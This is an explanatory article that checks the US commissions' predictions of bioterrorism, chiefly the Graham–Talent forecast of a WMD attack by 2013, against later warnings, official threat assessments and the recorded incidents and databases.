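# US commissions' predictions of bioterrorism and the record since

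## The 2008 forecast and the reasoning behind it

Bioterrorism is the use or threatened use of disease-causing microbes or biological toxins by a non-state actor for political, religious or ideological ends. The agents include the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague, the smallpox virus, and toxins such as ricin. Using the same agents for private ends, such as murder or extortion, is usually called biocrime. Biological weapons are classed as weapons of mass destruction (WMD), along with nuclear, chemical and radiological weapons, although US criminal law defines that term much more broadly.

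Most official warnings about bioterrorism are threat assessments, which judge who might attack, with what and how well, usually without a probability or deadline. In December 2008, a commission created by the US Congress made a forecast that could be checked afterwards. Led by two former senators, the Democrat Bob Graham and the Republican Jim Talent, it judged that a terrorist attack with a weapon of mass destruction was more likely than not by the end of 2013. It also judged that terrorists could get and use a biological weapon more easily than a nuclear one. No mass-casualty biological attack, meaning one that kills or injures large numbers of people, followed in those five years.

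Analysts of bioterrorism assess intent and capability separately. Intent means wanting to use a biological weapon enough to attempt it. Capability is the skill, materials and organisation needed to make and deliver one. An attack requires both, and evidence of one is not evidence of the other. For example, a group may want anthrax but have nobody who can grow it, while thousands of microbiologists could grow it but have no wish to hurt anyone. Much of the dispute over the 2008 forecast is about how quickly people with the intent could have acquired the capability.

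### The commission

The forecast grew out of the inquiries that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. The 9/11 Commission had written that the greatest danger of another catastrophe would come if the most dangerous terrorists acquired the most dangerous weapons. In 2007 Congress passed a law to carry out the 9/11 Commission's recommendations, and the law set up the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism, or Graham–Talent Commission. Its nine members had 180 days to assess all the government's efforts to prevent the spread of weapons of mass destruction and their use by terrorists.

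According to its report, *World at Risk* (2008), the commission hired more than two dozen staff, interviewed over 250 officials and outside experts, and held eight major meetings and one public hearing. The preface opens with the September 2008 bombing that wrecked the Marriott hotel in Islamabad and killed more than fifty people. The members had planned to stay there and were in Kuwait, waiting for their flight to Islamabad, when the bomb went off.

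The mandate covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Early on, the members decided to write only about biological and nuclear weapons, because those could kill the most people. They made 13 recommendations, though one press account incorrectly reported 15.

### What the sentence predicts

In the first sentence of its executive summary, the commission predicted that "unless the world community acts decisively and with great urgency", terrorists will "more likely than not" attack with a weapon of mass destruction "somewhere in the world by the end of 2013".

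"More likely than not" means a probability above one half, in this case over 61 months. If the risk is the same every month, that is at least roughly 13 per cent a year, or about one attack every seven years. The commission never gave an annual figure.

The "unless" condition is harder to assess because the commission set no standard for decisive action. A defender of the forecast could therefore attribute five years without the predicted attack to good policy rather than to a bad forecast.

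The prediction said "somewhere in the world", so an attack in any country would have fulfilled it. Some of the press missed this. The Register's *Censored scenes from the Congress WMD report* quoted the Houston Chronicle as saying that the United States itself could expect such an attack before 2013.

The forecast's largest gap is that it does not say how many people must be killed or injured for a weapon to count as "used". The commission's reason for choosing biological and nuclear weapons suggests that it had mass casualties in mind, but an envelope of anthrax powder is also a biological weapon. At a January 2009 hearing, transcribed in the House Armed Services Committee's *Preventing Weapons of Mass Destruction Proliferation and Terrorism* (2010), Graham said that terrorists had not yet used WMD against US interests or anywhere in the world. He evidently did not count the anthrax letters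 of 2001, although they killed five people and his own report counts them as bioterrorism. By that standard, a repeat of the letters would not have fulfilled the forecast.

The claim about biological weapons is in a separate sentence, which states that terrorists are "more likely to be able to obtain and use" one than a nuclear weapon. This comparison gives no probability for either kind of attack, so a reader could accept it and still think both very unlikely.

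### The argument for it

The commission made its case about bioterrorism in a short chapter that is much more careful than the headline. It began with the opportunity that poor laboratory security could give terrorists. The Government Accountability Office, the investigative arm of Congress, had inspected the five US laboratories cleared to work with the deadliest viruses. One met only three of 15 security controls and another met only four, yet both satisfied the federal regulator.

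The commission wrote that the threat has two ingredients, motivation and capability, and that motivation "is clearly present". Its evidence for this was narrow, because it concerned only al-Qaeda and was mostly seven years old by then. Al-Qaeda had once run a biological weapons programme, and the commission thought it unlikely that the group had lost interest. The chapter names earlier groups that had tried, but does not estimate how many were trying in 2008.

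The commission acknowledged that government officials and outside experts believed no terrorist group had an operational capability for a mass-casualty attack. To turn a germ into a weapon, a group has to obtain a virulent strain, grow it, process it and spread it as an aerosol, a cloud of particles that people inhale. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with ample money and scientific expertise, released a harmless vaccine strain of anthrax over Tokyo. The commission concluded from this failure that "one should not oversimplify or exaggerate the threat of bioterrorism".

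The commission judged an attack probable within five years, even though terrorists who wanted to carry one out lacked the ability, because they could recruit people with the necessary skills. In 2006 Charles Allen, the intelligence chief of the Department of Homeland Security, had told Congress that the threat could grow rapidly if a group recruited experts from a national biological warfare programme. The commission concluded that the country should worry less about terrorists learning biology than about biologists becoming terrorists. It had a recent example in Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's own biodefence laboratory, whom the Justice Department had named in August 2008 as the sender of the 2001 letters.

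The example shows what a trained insider with a good laboratory can make, but not that a terrorist organisation can find, keep and equip such a person. In the chapter's own account of al-Qaeda's hiring, one specialist quit over his pay and another fled.

The commission's other reason for alarm was the spread of biotechnology. Scientists had assembled the polio virus and the 1918 influenza strain from synthetic genetic material, and the commission expected that it would soon be possible to make nearly any virus whose sequence was known, including smallpox. But it listed this under future threats, and wrote that biology and malevolent intentions were likely to meet "sooner or later", without giving a date. In a later chapter, *Biological Proliferation and Terrorism*, it called anthrax the most likely near-term biological threat. Anthrax is an old agent that needs no gene synthesis, so advances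 in synthesis gave little support to a forecast that ended in 2013.

The commission made a better case for ranking biological terrorism above nuclear terrorism. It argued that obtaining and spreading a pathogen involves fewer technical hurdles than stealing or producing weapons-grade uranium or plutonium and building a bomb. Talent added at the House Armed Services Committee hearing that scarce material would probably limit nuclear terrorists to a single bomb, whereas a group that had made one biological weapon could make more and strike the same city two or three times.

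None of this establishes a probability above 50 per cent, and the commission published no calculation that does. Such a calculation would need the number of groups making a serious attempt and the chance that any one of them would recruit the right people, obtain a virulent strain, produce enough of it and disperse it well. If, for illustration, each of those four steps had an even chance of success and the steps were independent, one group would succeed one time in sixteen. It would take eleven such groups, all trying within the five years, to push the overall chance above one half, and nothing in the chapter suggests that the commission knew of that many.

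The report gives numbers only for the consequences of an attack. In a government planning scenario it cites, a truck sprays anthrax through a city, exposing 328,848 people and killing 13,208. The commission admitted that the threat was difficult to quantify but said this made it no less real. That is true, but a real threat can still have a probability far below 50 percent. Arms Control Wonk's blog post *WMD Terrorism Commission Report* (2008) compared the document with the Gilpatric Report of 1965, a 22-page study of nuclear proliferation, and remarked that the older report had at least "made an argument".

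Talent told the House hearing that people often asked why the commission had chosen 2013. He said the members' interviews, documents and travel had convinced them that the threat was near-term, not 10 or 25 years away, and that they wanted Congress to treat it as urgent. That answer explains why the forecast had a deadline, but not why the commission put the odds of an attack before then at better than even.

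### The government estimate

Mike McConnell, the Director of National Intelligence, who led the US intelligence agencies, gave an estimate similar to the commission's. He spoke at Harvard on 2 December 2008, the date on the commission's letter to President Bush. When an audience member asked him to compare nuclear terrorism with bioterrorism, he said that among weapons that could kill "many, many people", his agencies judged biological ones the most likely (transcript in McConnell 2008, *Remarks and Q&A by the Director of National Intelligence*). He put the chance of an attack with one of these weapons, somewhere in the world within five years, at better than even.

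McConnell's statement closely matches the commission's sentence, but he listed "chemical, biological, nuclear" weapons, while the commission left out chemical ones. The difference matters because the chance of an attack with any of three kinds of weapon can exceed one half even if the chance for two of them does not. Chemical weapons may have added little to McConnell's estimate, since he ranked biological weapons first. But he gave only the conclusion, in an unscripted answer, and did not explain how his analysts had reached it.

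Graham used this agreement to support the forecast, telling the House committee that it was the intelligence community's assessment as well as the commission's. In its later reports, the commission said McConnell had publicly agreed with its finding.

One of the commissioners, Henry Sokolski, who ran a research group called the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, described the relationship the other way round. The Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings* reports him as saying, in a January 2009 interview with the association's magazine, that the 2013 prediction depended on a government estimate. If so, McConnell's agreement was not independent support for the prediction. Sokolski also said the estimate allowed for a "single letter bomb that might kill one or several people", an "extremely unlikely" nuclear attack, or no attack at all. That is hard to reconcile with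 McConnell's talk of mass death. If Sokolski was right, the figure above 50 per cent applied to a much milder event than most readers of *World at Risk* would have pictured.

### Criticism and replies

Sokolski signed the report, and his dissent, *Additional View of Commissioner Henry Sokolski*, was mostly about nuclear matters. He agreed that biological terrorism was likelier than nuclear terrorism but called the report imbalanced because it put terrorists ahead of states that were acquiring or enlarging nuclear arsenals. He also complained of poor access to intelligence. Fewer than half of the commissioners received a single classified briefing on North Korea, and fewer than half received one on Iran. He did not make the same complaint about the biological evidence.

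Representative Jane Harman, a Democrat who chaired the House subcommittee on intelligence and terrorism risk, responded on the day of publication. "It's time to retire the fear card," she said, and called for informing the public instead of terrifying it. The Register reports that she also called much of the report important. She objected to its tone but did not offer a different probability estimate.

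Milton Leitenberg, a biological weapons specialist who had long criticised US estimates of this threat, objected to the substance of the forecast. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of Bioterrorism* (Leitenberg, 2009), published three months after the forecast, argues that American officials confuse vulnerability assessments, which estimate how much harm an attack by a competent enemy would do, with threat assessments, which examine whether any such enemy exists. Planning scenarios with thousands of dead are vulnerability assessments, but in his view officials kept presenting them as threat assessments.

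He then set out what a real threat assessment would contain. The number of states that Washington suspected of having offensive biological programmes had fallen by at least a third since 2001. He found no evidence that any state had ever helped terrorists with such weapons. Non-state actors had made few serious attempts, and no known terrorist organisation had mastered even elementary microbiology. He considered the 2001 letters an outlier, the work of a trained scientist with access to virulent strains and excellent working conditions.

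Leitenberg equally doubted the official numbers. In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security had ranked 28 biological agents by risk, multiplying the likelihood of various attacks by their projected consequences. The likelihoods came partly from intelligence and partly from the judgement of dozens of experts. In *Assessing the Threat of Bioterrorism*, Leitenberg argued that if hardly any group was running a weapons programme, the intelligence agencies had almost nothing to feed into the model, and its output was a theoretical exercise. He also feared that the warnings could bring about what they predicted. He quoted a 1999 message in which al-Qaeda's deputy leader wrote that the group had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

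Leitenberg's case rests on public information, which would not reveal a well-hidden programme. But the commission did not point to a hidden programme either. It accepted the intelligence agencies' view of the "current rudimentary nature of terrorist capabilities", a phrase Leitenberg quoted. The two sides therefore agreed about terrorists' current capabilities but disagreed about how fast they could change. The commission plausibly argued that terrorists could advance by recruiting a scientist, but it had no evidence of how often this happens. Leitenberg told The Register that the commission had not consulted him, although one of its staff had everything he had written.

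Graham had an answer to the charge that a small attack might satisfy the forecast. At a public discussion on 11 December 2008, he pointed out that the anthrax letters killed five people but cost the government and the economy billions of dollars. *World at Risk* cites an estimate of more than $6 billion, from about 15 grams of spores. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks small attacks are trivial. Its drawback as a defence of the forecast is that it treats as grave the kind of attack he left out six weeks later, when he told the House that terrorists had never used a WMD.

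Many people concerned with the subject liked the commission's recommendations. In *Experts Respond to Commission on WMD Proliferation and Terrorism Report*, written for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Tomero and Pearson (2008) welcomed the call for tighter oversight of laboratories and more effort on prevention. Neither commented on the odds of an attack, and a person can support better security for anthrax stocks without believing that an attack is probable.

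### The follow-up reports

Congress extended the commission for a year to let it press for its recommendations. In October 2009 the commission published a progress report, *The Clock Is Ticking*, which repeats the forecast word for word and counts 323 days since the forecast's release. The commission praised several new reviews of laboratory security but complained that the administration had asked for only $305 million for the agency that develops vaccines and drugs against biological attack, about a tenth of what was needed.

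The report's most extreme estimate, attributed to an intelligence community study, was that one or two kilograms of anthrax spores released from a crop duster could kill more Americans than died in the Second World War. Leitenberg called this inconceivable and thought such a release would more likely kill hundreds.

The report card of January 2010, by the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism (2010), gave the government 17 grades. Three were F:

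- the capacity to respond rapidly to a biological attack
- the reform of congressional oversight, with homeland security spread over more than 80 committees and subcommittees
- the recruitment of a new generation of national security experts

The review of security for dangerous pathogens and the national strategy for tracing microbes to their source each earned an A. On rapid response, Graham and Talent cited the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic. Despite months of warning, most Americans could not get a vaccine before the pandemic peaked.

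The forecast applied unless decisive action was taken, and these grades help show whether it was. Graham and Talent wrote that the risk had continued to grow since 2008 and that defensive efforts were falling behind. Their account implies that decisive action had not been taken in the first fourteen months.

Graham and Talent also gave four grounds for the original assessment: terrorists were trying to acquire WMD, such weapons suited their tactics, they had the reach and organisation to obtain and use them, and the spread of nuclear material and biotechnology was multiplying their opportunities. These are reasons to worry, but none is a rate from which to derive a probability. The passage on organisation also differs from *World at Risk*, which had reported that no group had an operational capability for a mass-casualty attack. The report card described the development and use of bioweapons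 by terrorists as "well within their present capabilities", but its next sentence again made that capability depend on recruiting skilled scientists. It cited no new evidence of biological work by any group.

The commission kept the forecast's odds and deadline in both documents, and in 2010 it described the expected event in stronger terms, as an attack, probably biological, that would "fundamentally change the character of life for the world's democracies". Keeping the same odds with less time left implied a higher monthly risk. If the monthly risk is constant, a 50 per cent chance of an attack over 61 months falls to about 41 per cent after 14 months without one. To still call an attack "more likely than not" in the remaining 47 months, the commission had to believe that the monthly risk had risen by about 30 per cent. Graham and Talent did say that the risk was rising, but not by how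 much.

Critics responded within days. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Biological Threats* (2010), first published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, said that the commission exaggerated the threat. It argued that the exercises behind the catastrophic predictions often used unrealistic values for how a disease behaves and routinely ignored how hard it would be for terrorists to organise such an attack.

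The report card states that plans must assume that whatever is likely on the current course "WILL occur". This may explain why the commission was so little troubled by the lack of calculations behind its forecast. The rule is defensible for planners, since a government may sensibly prepare for a catastrophe with a one-in-twenty chance. But a government can prepare for a catastrophe without calling it likely, and the commission had called one likely by a specific date.

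## What other commissions and official assessments have said

Nine years before *World at Risk*, another panel created by Congress studied the same danger and declined to call a catastrophic attack likely. The Advisory Panel to Assess Domestic Response Capabilities for Terrorism Involving Weapons of Mass Destruction was commonly known as the Gilmore Commission, after its chairman, Jim Gilmore, the governor of Virginia. It issued five annual reports between 1999 and 2003, with support from analysts at the research organisation RAND.

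### The Gilmore Commission

The Gilmore Commission's *First Annual Report to The President and The Congress* (1999) opens with the view, then common among officials in Washington, that a terrorist attack with a weapon of mass destruction was "not a question of if, but when". The panel objected that people who described catastrophic attacks as "not only possible but probable" were misrepresenting the range of threats. It did not reject the "if, but when" view outright, since it went on to ask in the same preface how the country should prepare for the "When".

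The panel based its doubts on the technical steps that *World at Risk* later listed, and stressed that a group would also have to test its product throughout. It put the cost of a suitable laboratory at $200,000 to $2 million. It also cited an estimate that about 90 per cent of the microbes in a liquid preparation would die during spraying, before sunlight and weather killed more.

The panel thought that staffing might be the greatest hurdle. A group would need skilled scientists who were willing to commit mass murder and could work carefully in a group that was likely to be paranoid. The panel thought such an atmosphere had probably contributed to Aum Shinrikyo's failure. It called recruitment, the step on which the Graham–Talent Commission later based its forecast, a "profound organizational roadblock".

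It concluded that weapons able to kill thousands or tens of thousands appeared, "at least for now", to be beyond the vast majority of terrorist organisations and many states. It accepted that terrorists could kill smaller numbers, and perhaps cause serious casualties in the hundreds. It also thought governments were unlikely to give terrorists such weapons, because doing so would mean losing control of the weapons and risking retaliation, possibly nuclear.

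GAO, Congress's investigative agency, had reached a similar view three months earlier. Its report *Combating Terrorism* (1999) concluded that terrorists working outside a state-run laboratory would face "extraordinary challenges" in causing mass casualties with a biological agent. The report defined mass casualties as 1,000 or more, according to an opening statement at an October 1999 U.S. House hearing.

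The Gilmore panel only ranked the likelihood of different kinds of attack. It judged smaller attacks more likely than catastrophic ones "in the near term" and expected conventional explosives to remain terrorists' preferred weapon. The anthrax letters of 2001 fit that ranking well. But the panel never defined the near term, and it warned that new discoveries could change the situation dramatically. A mass-casualty attack in 2005 would therefore not clearly have proved it wrong.

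The panel cared about the ranking because the government was already directing money toward catastrophic scenarios. The health department's bioterrorism budget was $7 million in 1996, and the request for 2000 was $230 million. The panel feared that a country preparing only for tens of thousands of casualties might fail to help the dozens hurt in a smaller attack.

### The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense

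The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a private group of former senior officials, has been the most persistent source of warnings since the Graham–Talent Commission closed. It began in 2014 as the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense, and private donors fund it. The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, was its fiscal sponsor for years, and the Atlantic Council, another think tank, now hosts it. Former senator Joseph Lieberman and Tom Ridge, a former secretary of homeland security, led it for its first decade.

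Its first major report, *A National Blueprint for Biodefense* (2015), made 33 recommendations, divided into 87 action items. *Biodefense in Crisis* (2021) restated the message that the country was "dangerously vulnerable" to biological threats, including a pandemic or a terrorist attack. The 2015 report set a deadline only for the government, which the commission thought could carry out every recommendation within five years. By the commission's count in 2021, the government had completed three of the 87 items, taken some action on 56 and none on 22, and taken emergency measures on the other six because of COVID-19. The commission's account of the threat could not be scored item by item in this way.

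The closest thing to a dated forecast in the 2021 report came from Ron Klain, who had coordinated the White House response to Ebola. As a guest at a commission meeting in May 2017, he said he expected a catastrophe "sometime during this President's tenure". He pictured hundreds of thousands of deaths in a remote part of the world, with the United States possibly next, and named an epidemic as the most likely cause. His forecast was about disease in general and did not mention terrorists. Klain gave no probability and was wrong about the place, but he was right about the kind of event and the period, since COVID-19 arrived before that presidential term ended.

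The commission itself wrote in 2021 that the biological threat had grown every year since 2014, but did not say how it had measured the growth. It said that terrorists "remain interested in the asymmetric advantages that bioterrorism affords them" and were still posting instructional material online. It also said that China, Iran, North Korea and Russia were investing heavily in biotechnology with possible military uses, and that US facilities handling dangerous pathogens were "unacceptably insecure". It warned that the next biological event could be worse than COVID-19 and could "happen at any time". Publishing instructions is some evidence of intent but weak evidence of capability, and the passage gives no count of people who tried to follow them.

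*The National Blueprint for Biodefense* (2024), the commission's fourteenth report, expanded the list to 36 recommendations and 185 action items. It opens with an imaginary congressional hearing into biological attacks on 4 July 2025, in which a genetically modified Nipah virus has killed at least 280,000 Americans. The commission presented the attacks as hypothetical, so the fact that they did not happen is not evidence for or against its warnings. The imaginary chairman does not know whether "some nation or terrorist group" was responsible. The scenario leaves out who would want to carry out such attacks and how they managed it, which makes it what Leitenberg would call a vulnerability assessment.

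The chapter on threats deals with deliberate, natural and accidental outbreaks in turn:

- **Terrorists.** The commission wrote that established and new terrorist groups, domestic militias and lone attackers "express intent to use biological weapons and show some capacity to develop them". It also cited reports that Islamic State had the necessary tools and know-how.
- **States.** It relied on the State Department, which had concluded that Russia and North Korea had active offensive programmes and that China and Iran might.
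- **Accidents.** It counted at least 170 reported accidental releases of the most tightly regulated pathogens and toxins in 2022, and 69 maximum-containment laboratories worldwide in 2023, including those still planned or under construction.
- **Nature.** It argued that nobody could still regard an event like COVID-19 as a once-in-a-century occurrence.

The chapter also describes what had changed since the Gilmore panel wrote. Canadian researchers had built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from its DNA sequence in 2016, and the commission expected cheap desktop machines that print whole genomes. It argued that engineered organisms might not need sophisticated delivery. This is a serious answer to part of the 1999 analysis, because a contagious virus can spread without a good sprayer. The commission said much less about how a terrorist group would find, keep and manage the scientists.

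In its executive summary, the commission repeated the old phrase, writing that the question remains "not if, but when, we confront another biological event", whether an attack or a pandemic. A pandemic alone would make that true, so the statement doesn't indicate how likely an attack is. The commission also listed four earlier panels that had issued warnings, including the Graham–Talent Commission but not the Gilmore Commission. The passage doesn't mention the Graham–Talent forecast for 2013.

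Since then the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense has published reports on toxins and on military biodefence. After a public meeting on 4 June 2026 called "Pandora's Prompt", it added artificial intelligence as the sixteenth item on its list of technology priorities for biodefence. It described AI as changing people's ability to create, detect and counter biological threats, again without giving a date.

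### The government's own assessments

The US intelligence agencies publish a threat assessment every year. The Bipartisan Commission noted that Dan Coats, then Director of National Intelligence, used the 2019 assessment to warn Congress about how easily biological weapons could be developed. The newest edition, announced on 18 March 2026 in ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), has a different emphasis.

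In that edition, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) discusses biological weapons only in connection with states. It judges that adversary states "probably" maintain offensive chemical and biological programmes, and that China, North Korea and Russia probably know how to make and use traditional pathogens and toxins. It adds that advances in biotechnology could lead to new biological threats or accidental releases. The terrorism section does not mention biological weapons. It describes al-Qaeda and Islamic State as much weaker than at their peaks, and names lone attackers already living in the United States as the most likely danger there. Its leading example is the New Orleans attack of New Year's Day 2025, which killed 15 people. The AI section covers targeting, weapons design, cyber operations and competition with China, but does not discuss whether AI could help bioterrorists.

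The omission is only limited evidence, because the document is unclassified and selective. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) pointed out that it also leaves out AI-driven disinformation. Still, if the agencies had thought a terrorist biological attack was likely within a year, the document was an obvious place to say so. The National Intelligence Council, in a longer-range outlook covered by HSToday's *AI, Augmented Reality Could Expand Terrorists’ Capability for Spectacular Attacks*, expected most terrorists to keep using small arms and homemade bombs over the next two decades. It also expected terrorists to seek weapons of mass destruction.

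The Department of Homeland Security has addressed AI more directly, in an April 2024 report on whether AI could help people develop biological weapons. President Biden had requested the assessment in a 2023 executive order. Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024) quoted the report's central warning, that wide access to advanced AI "may create novel risks" by improving hostile actors' ability to "conceptualize and conduct" chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Researchers call this help uplift, meaning the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task from using an AI system. The report also described benefits for biosecurity, according to Axios' *DHS* (2024). The quoted warning is about what AI could add to someone's ability and does not cover how many people would use it that way.

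The department's general threat assessment is vaguer. *DHS Publishes 2025 Homeland Threat Assessment* (Edwards, 2024) reported that in the 2025 edition the department expected the threat environment to "remain high". As of mid-March 2026, the department had not published another such assessment since President Trump took office, according to *DHS hasn’t published a threat report since Trump took office* (The Independent, 2026). The journalist Ken Klippenstein obtained a draft of the 2026 edition. According to his article *Leaked Doc*, the department ranks domestic extremists in the draft as the most active plotters and expresses considerable concern about mass-casualty attacks. The article does not mention biological weapons.

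### Which claims can be scored

Of the claims below, only the one from 2008 is a dated forecast, meaning it names an event, a deadline and a likelihood, so anyone can check it afterwards. An undated warning lacks at least the deadline.

| Body | Year | Claim | Deadline | Likelihood | Can it be scored? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gilmore Commission | 1999 | Smaller attacks likelier than mass-casualty ones | "Near term" | Ranking only | Partly |
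| Graham–Talent Commission | 2008 | WMD attack somewhere in the world | End of 2013 | Above one half | Yes, once "use" is defined |
| Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense | 2015, 2021 | Country dangerously vulnerable to attack or pandemic | None | None | No |
| Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense | 2024 | Another attack or pandemic will come | None | Certain | It can only come true |
| Homeland Security, via Bloomberg Government | 2024 | AI may help people carry out attacks | None | "May" | No |
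| U.S. Intelligence Community | 2026 | States keep biological programmes; no claim about terrorists | About a year | "Probably" | Not on bioterrorism |

"Not if, but when" is a safe prediction because it holds for any constant annual chance of attack above zero. If that chance is *p*, the chance of at least one attack in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which approaches certainty as *n* grows. At 1 per cent a year, an attack becomes more likely than not after 69 years. At 0.1 per cent, it takes 693 years. The phrase is equally true in both cases, although the difference matters to a government. A decade without an attack should also lower anyone's estimate of *p*, but a body that never gave an estimate has no figure to revise.

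### Whether a warning needs a probability

Defenders of undated warnings usually argue that preparation should depend on how bad an attack would be and how exposed the country is, as well as on how likely an attack is. Even the sceptical Gilmore Commission accepted this, writing that prudence required precautions against catastrophic attacks "no matter how difficult or improbable" they might be.

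The defence is valid but incomplete, because how much to spend on precautions still depends on how likely an attack is. If an attack like the 2024 scenario, with its 280,000 deaths, has a one-in-100 chance of happening each year, the expected toll is 2,800 American lives a year. If the chance is one in 10,000, the expected toll is 28. For comparison, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense put US deaths in the 2018–2019 influenza season at nearly 57,000. Expected deaths are not the only consideration, since a single catastrophe can do damage that the same number of scattered deaths would not. But a hundredfold difference in probability should change a budget, and none of the commission's three main reports gives a figure that would help to choose between these probabilities.

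The commission's record is easier to defend on COVID-19. It warned in 2015 that the country was unready for a pandemic, and the country was plainly unready in 2020. The commission wrote in 2021 that the disease "has proven us correct", which is fair as a claim about preparedness for natural outbreaks. It is harder to know how much its recommendations would have helped. In 2021 the commission conceded that nobody would ever know what full use of the 2018 National Biodefense Strategy, one of its main proposals, might have achieved. By 2024, however, it was writing that "we know now" that prompt adoption of its 33 recommendations would have reduced the toll.

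The pandemic is very weak evidence about terrorists, however. Natural outbreaks have a record from which their frequency can be estimated, and the 2024 Blueprint lists SARS, the 2009 influenza pandemic, MERS, Ebola and Zika between the anthrax letters and COVID-19. The Blueprint also raises the possibility that COVID-19 began with a laboratory accident, but that would not be evidence of bioterrorism either. Natural outbreaks and accidents don't require motive, recruits or secrecy, the requirements that the Gilmore panel thought would stop most terrorists. In 2024, the commission claimed success for its "prediction in 2015" on natural diseases and accidental exposures, but did not include attacks.

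Much of what the commission wants, such as faster vaccines, better diagnostic tests and cleaner indoor air, would save lives in any outbreak, and there would be a case for it even if no terrorist ever tried to use a germ. The likelihood of an attack matters far more for measures aimed mainly at attacks, such as BioWatch, the Homeland Security system meant to detect airborne pathogens in large cities. The commission calls BioWatch "a waste of money" and wants a replacement that works. Whether a working replacement would be worth its price depends heavily on how often anyone is likely to release a pathogen over an American city.

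## How the forecast compares with the incident record

The commission's deadline passed on 31 December 2013. Six days later, in *Gauging the Risk from Bioterrorism*, Al Mauroni (2014) pointed out that terrorists had not attacked with a weapon of mass destruction in the United States or anywhere else. Mauroni directed the US Air Force Counterproliferation Center but wrote in a personal capacity. The only biological incidents he listed were numerous anthrax hoaxes using harmless white powder and "a few abortive attempts at using ricin", a poison found in castor beans.

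### What would have fulfilled the forecast

Mauroni reasonably set aside the FBI's definition of WMD, which he described as covering explosives and any amount of chemical, biological or radiological material. US prosecutors charged the surviving Boston Marathon bomber with using a weapon of mass destruction, although the weapons were home-made pressure-cooker bombs. Under the FBI's definition, the forecast came true in April 2013 and would come true in almost any five-year period. The commission had confined itself to nuclear and biological weapons, so it cannot have meant such an attack.

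The ricin letters of 2013 are harder to dismiss. In April a Mississippi man mailed ricin to President Obama, a US senator and a local judge. In May a Texas woman mailed it to Obama and the mayor of New York. Nobody died. Both senders pleaded guilty in federal court and were sentenced to 25 and 18 years in prison, respectively. "Abortive" does not quite describe these attacks, because both senders made the toxin, however crudely, and mailed it. But each was trying to get someone else arrested, the man a local rival and the woman her husband. That private motive puts the letters closer to biocrime than to bioterrorism, even though some of the targets were political.

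A reader who counts the letters could say that the forecast came true eight months before its deadline, and with the kind of weapon the commission thought more likely, but this is a very lenient test. The letters fall short of even the smallest attack in Sokolski's account of the underlying estimate, a letter bomb that kills one or several people. They fall much further short of Graham's own standard, which excluded the anthrax letters of 2001. The forecast was wrong if it referred to a mass-casualty attack.

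### The 1984 and 2001 attacks

Two attacks dominate the record of bioterrorism. The first took place in Oregon in 1984, where followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh had built a commune. They put *Salmonella*, a common cause of food poisoning, into restaurant salad bars in the town of The Dalles, and 751 people fell ill, but none died. *How Prepared Are We for Possible Bioterrorist Attacks*, a review for emergency doctors, adds that the cult also spread the bacteria in grocery stores. According to an article on COVID-19 and bioterrorism from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the cult only wanted to keep people from voting in a local election. Health officials at first blamed restaurant workers, and investigators took about a year to establish that the outbreak was deliberate.

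The second was the anthrax mailings of 2001. *Twenty-Five Years After Amerithrax* (Mauroni, 2026) describes two batches of letters. The first went to ABC, CBS, NBC and the New York Post, and probably to the National Enquirer, though investigators never found that letter. About three weeks later, two more reached the offices of senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. The spores in the first batch were brownish and clumped together, while those sent to the Senate were finer and floated freely. Five people died, and another 17 fell ill and recovered, six of them from the inhaled form and 11 from the much less dangerous skin form.

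The Oregon cult made hundreds of people ill with an ordinary germ and no special equipment, but killed nobody. The sender of the letters had a far deadlier agent and prepared it well, yet infected only 22 people. Unlike the commission's scenario of a truck spraying anthrax through a city, neither attack combined a lethal agent with a way to reach a large population.

The term "mass-casualty" is also loose. If an attack like the Oregon attack had happened in 2010, it would have fallen short of the 1,000-casualty threshold that GAO used in 1999, but a defender of the forecast could reasonably have counted it as a success.

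### What the databases count

Researchers who count bioterrorist incidents get different totals, even from the same database. Tin, Sabeti and Ciottone (2022) searched the Global Terrorism Database, which compiles media reports of terrorist attacks, and found 33 biological attacks between 1970 and 2019, with 9 deaths and 806 injuries. *From pandemics to preparedness*, a 2025 review of biosecurity threats, uses the same count. The Combating Terrorism Center article found 38 in the same database over the same years, out of more than 200,000 terrorist events.

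The University of Maryland keeps a separate database of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear events involving violent non-state actors. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* (Tin, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) counted 123 biological events in that database from 1990 to 2020, with 19 deaths and 59 injuries. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) relied on a list by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014. Only one of those incidents, the 2001 letters, killed anyone.

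| Count | Period | Biological events | Deaths | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Terrorism Database (Tin, Sabeti and Ciottone) | 1970–2019 | 33 | 9 | 806 |
| Global Terrorism Database (Combating Terrorism Center) | 1970–2019 | 38 | Not given | Not given |
| Maryland non-state-actor database (Tin and colleagues) | 1990–2020 | 123 | 19 | 59 |
| Gryphon Scientific (Millett and Snyder-Beattie) | 1972–2014 | 42 | 5 | Not given |

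The injury totals differ mostly because the Maryland database starts in 1990 and so excludes the Oregon attack, which accounts for about 93 per cent of the 806 injuries in the first row. Without that attack, the first row has 55 injuries, close to Maryland's 59.

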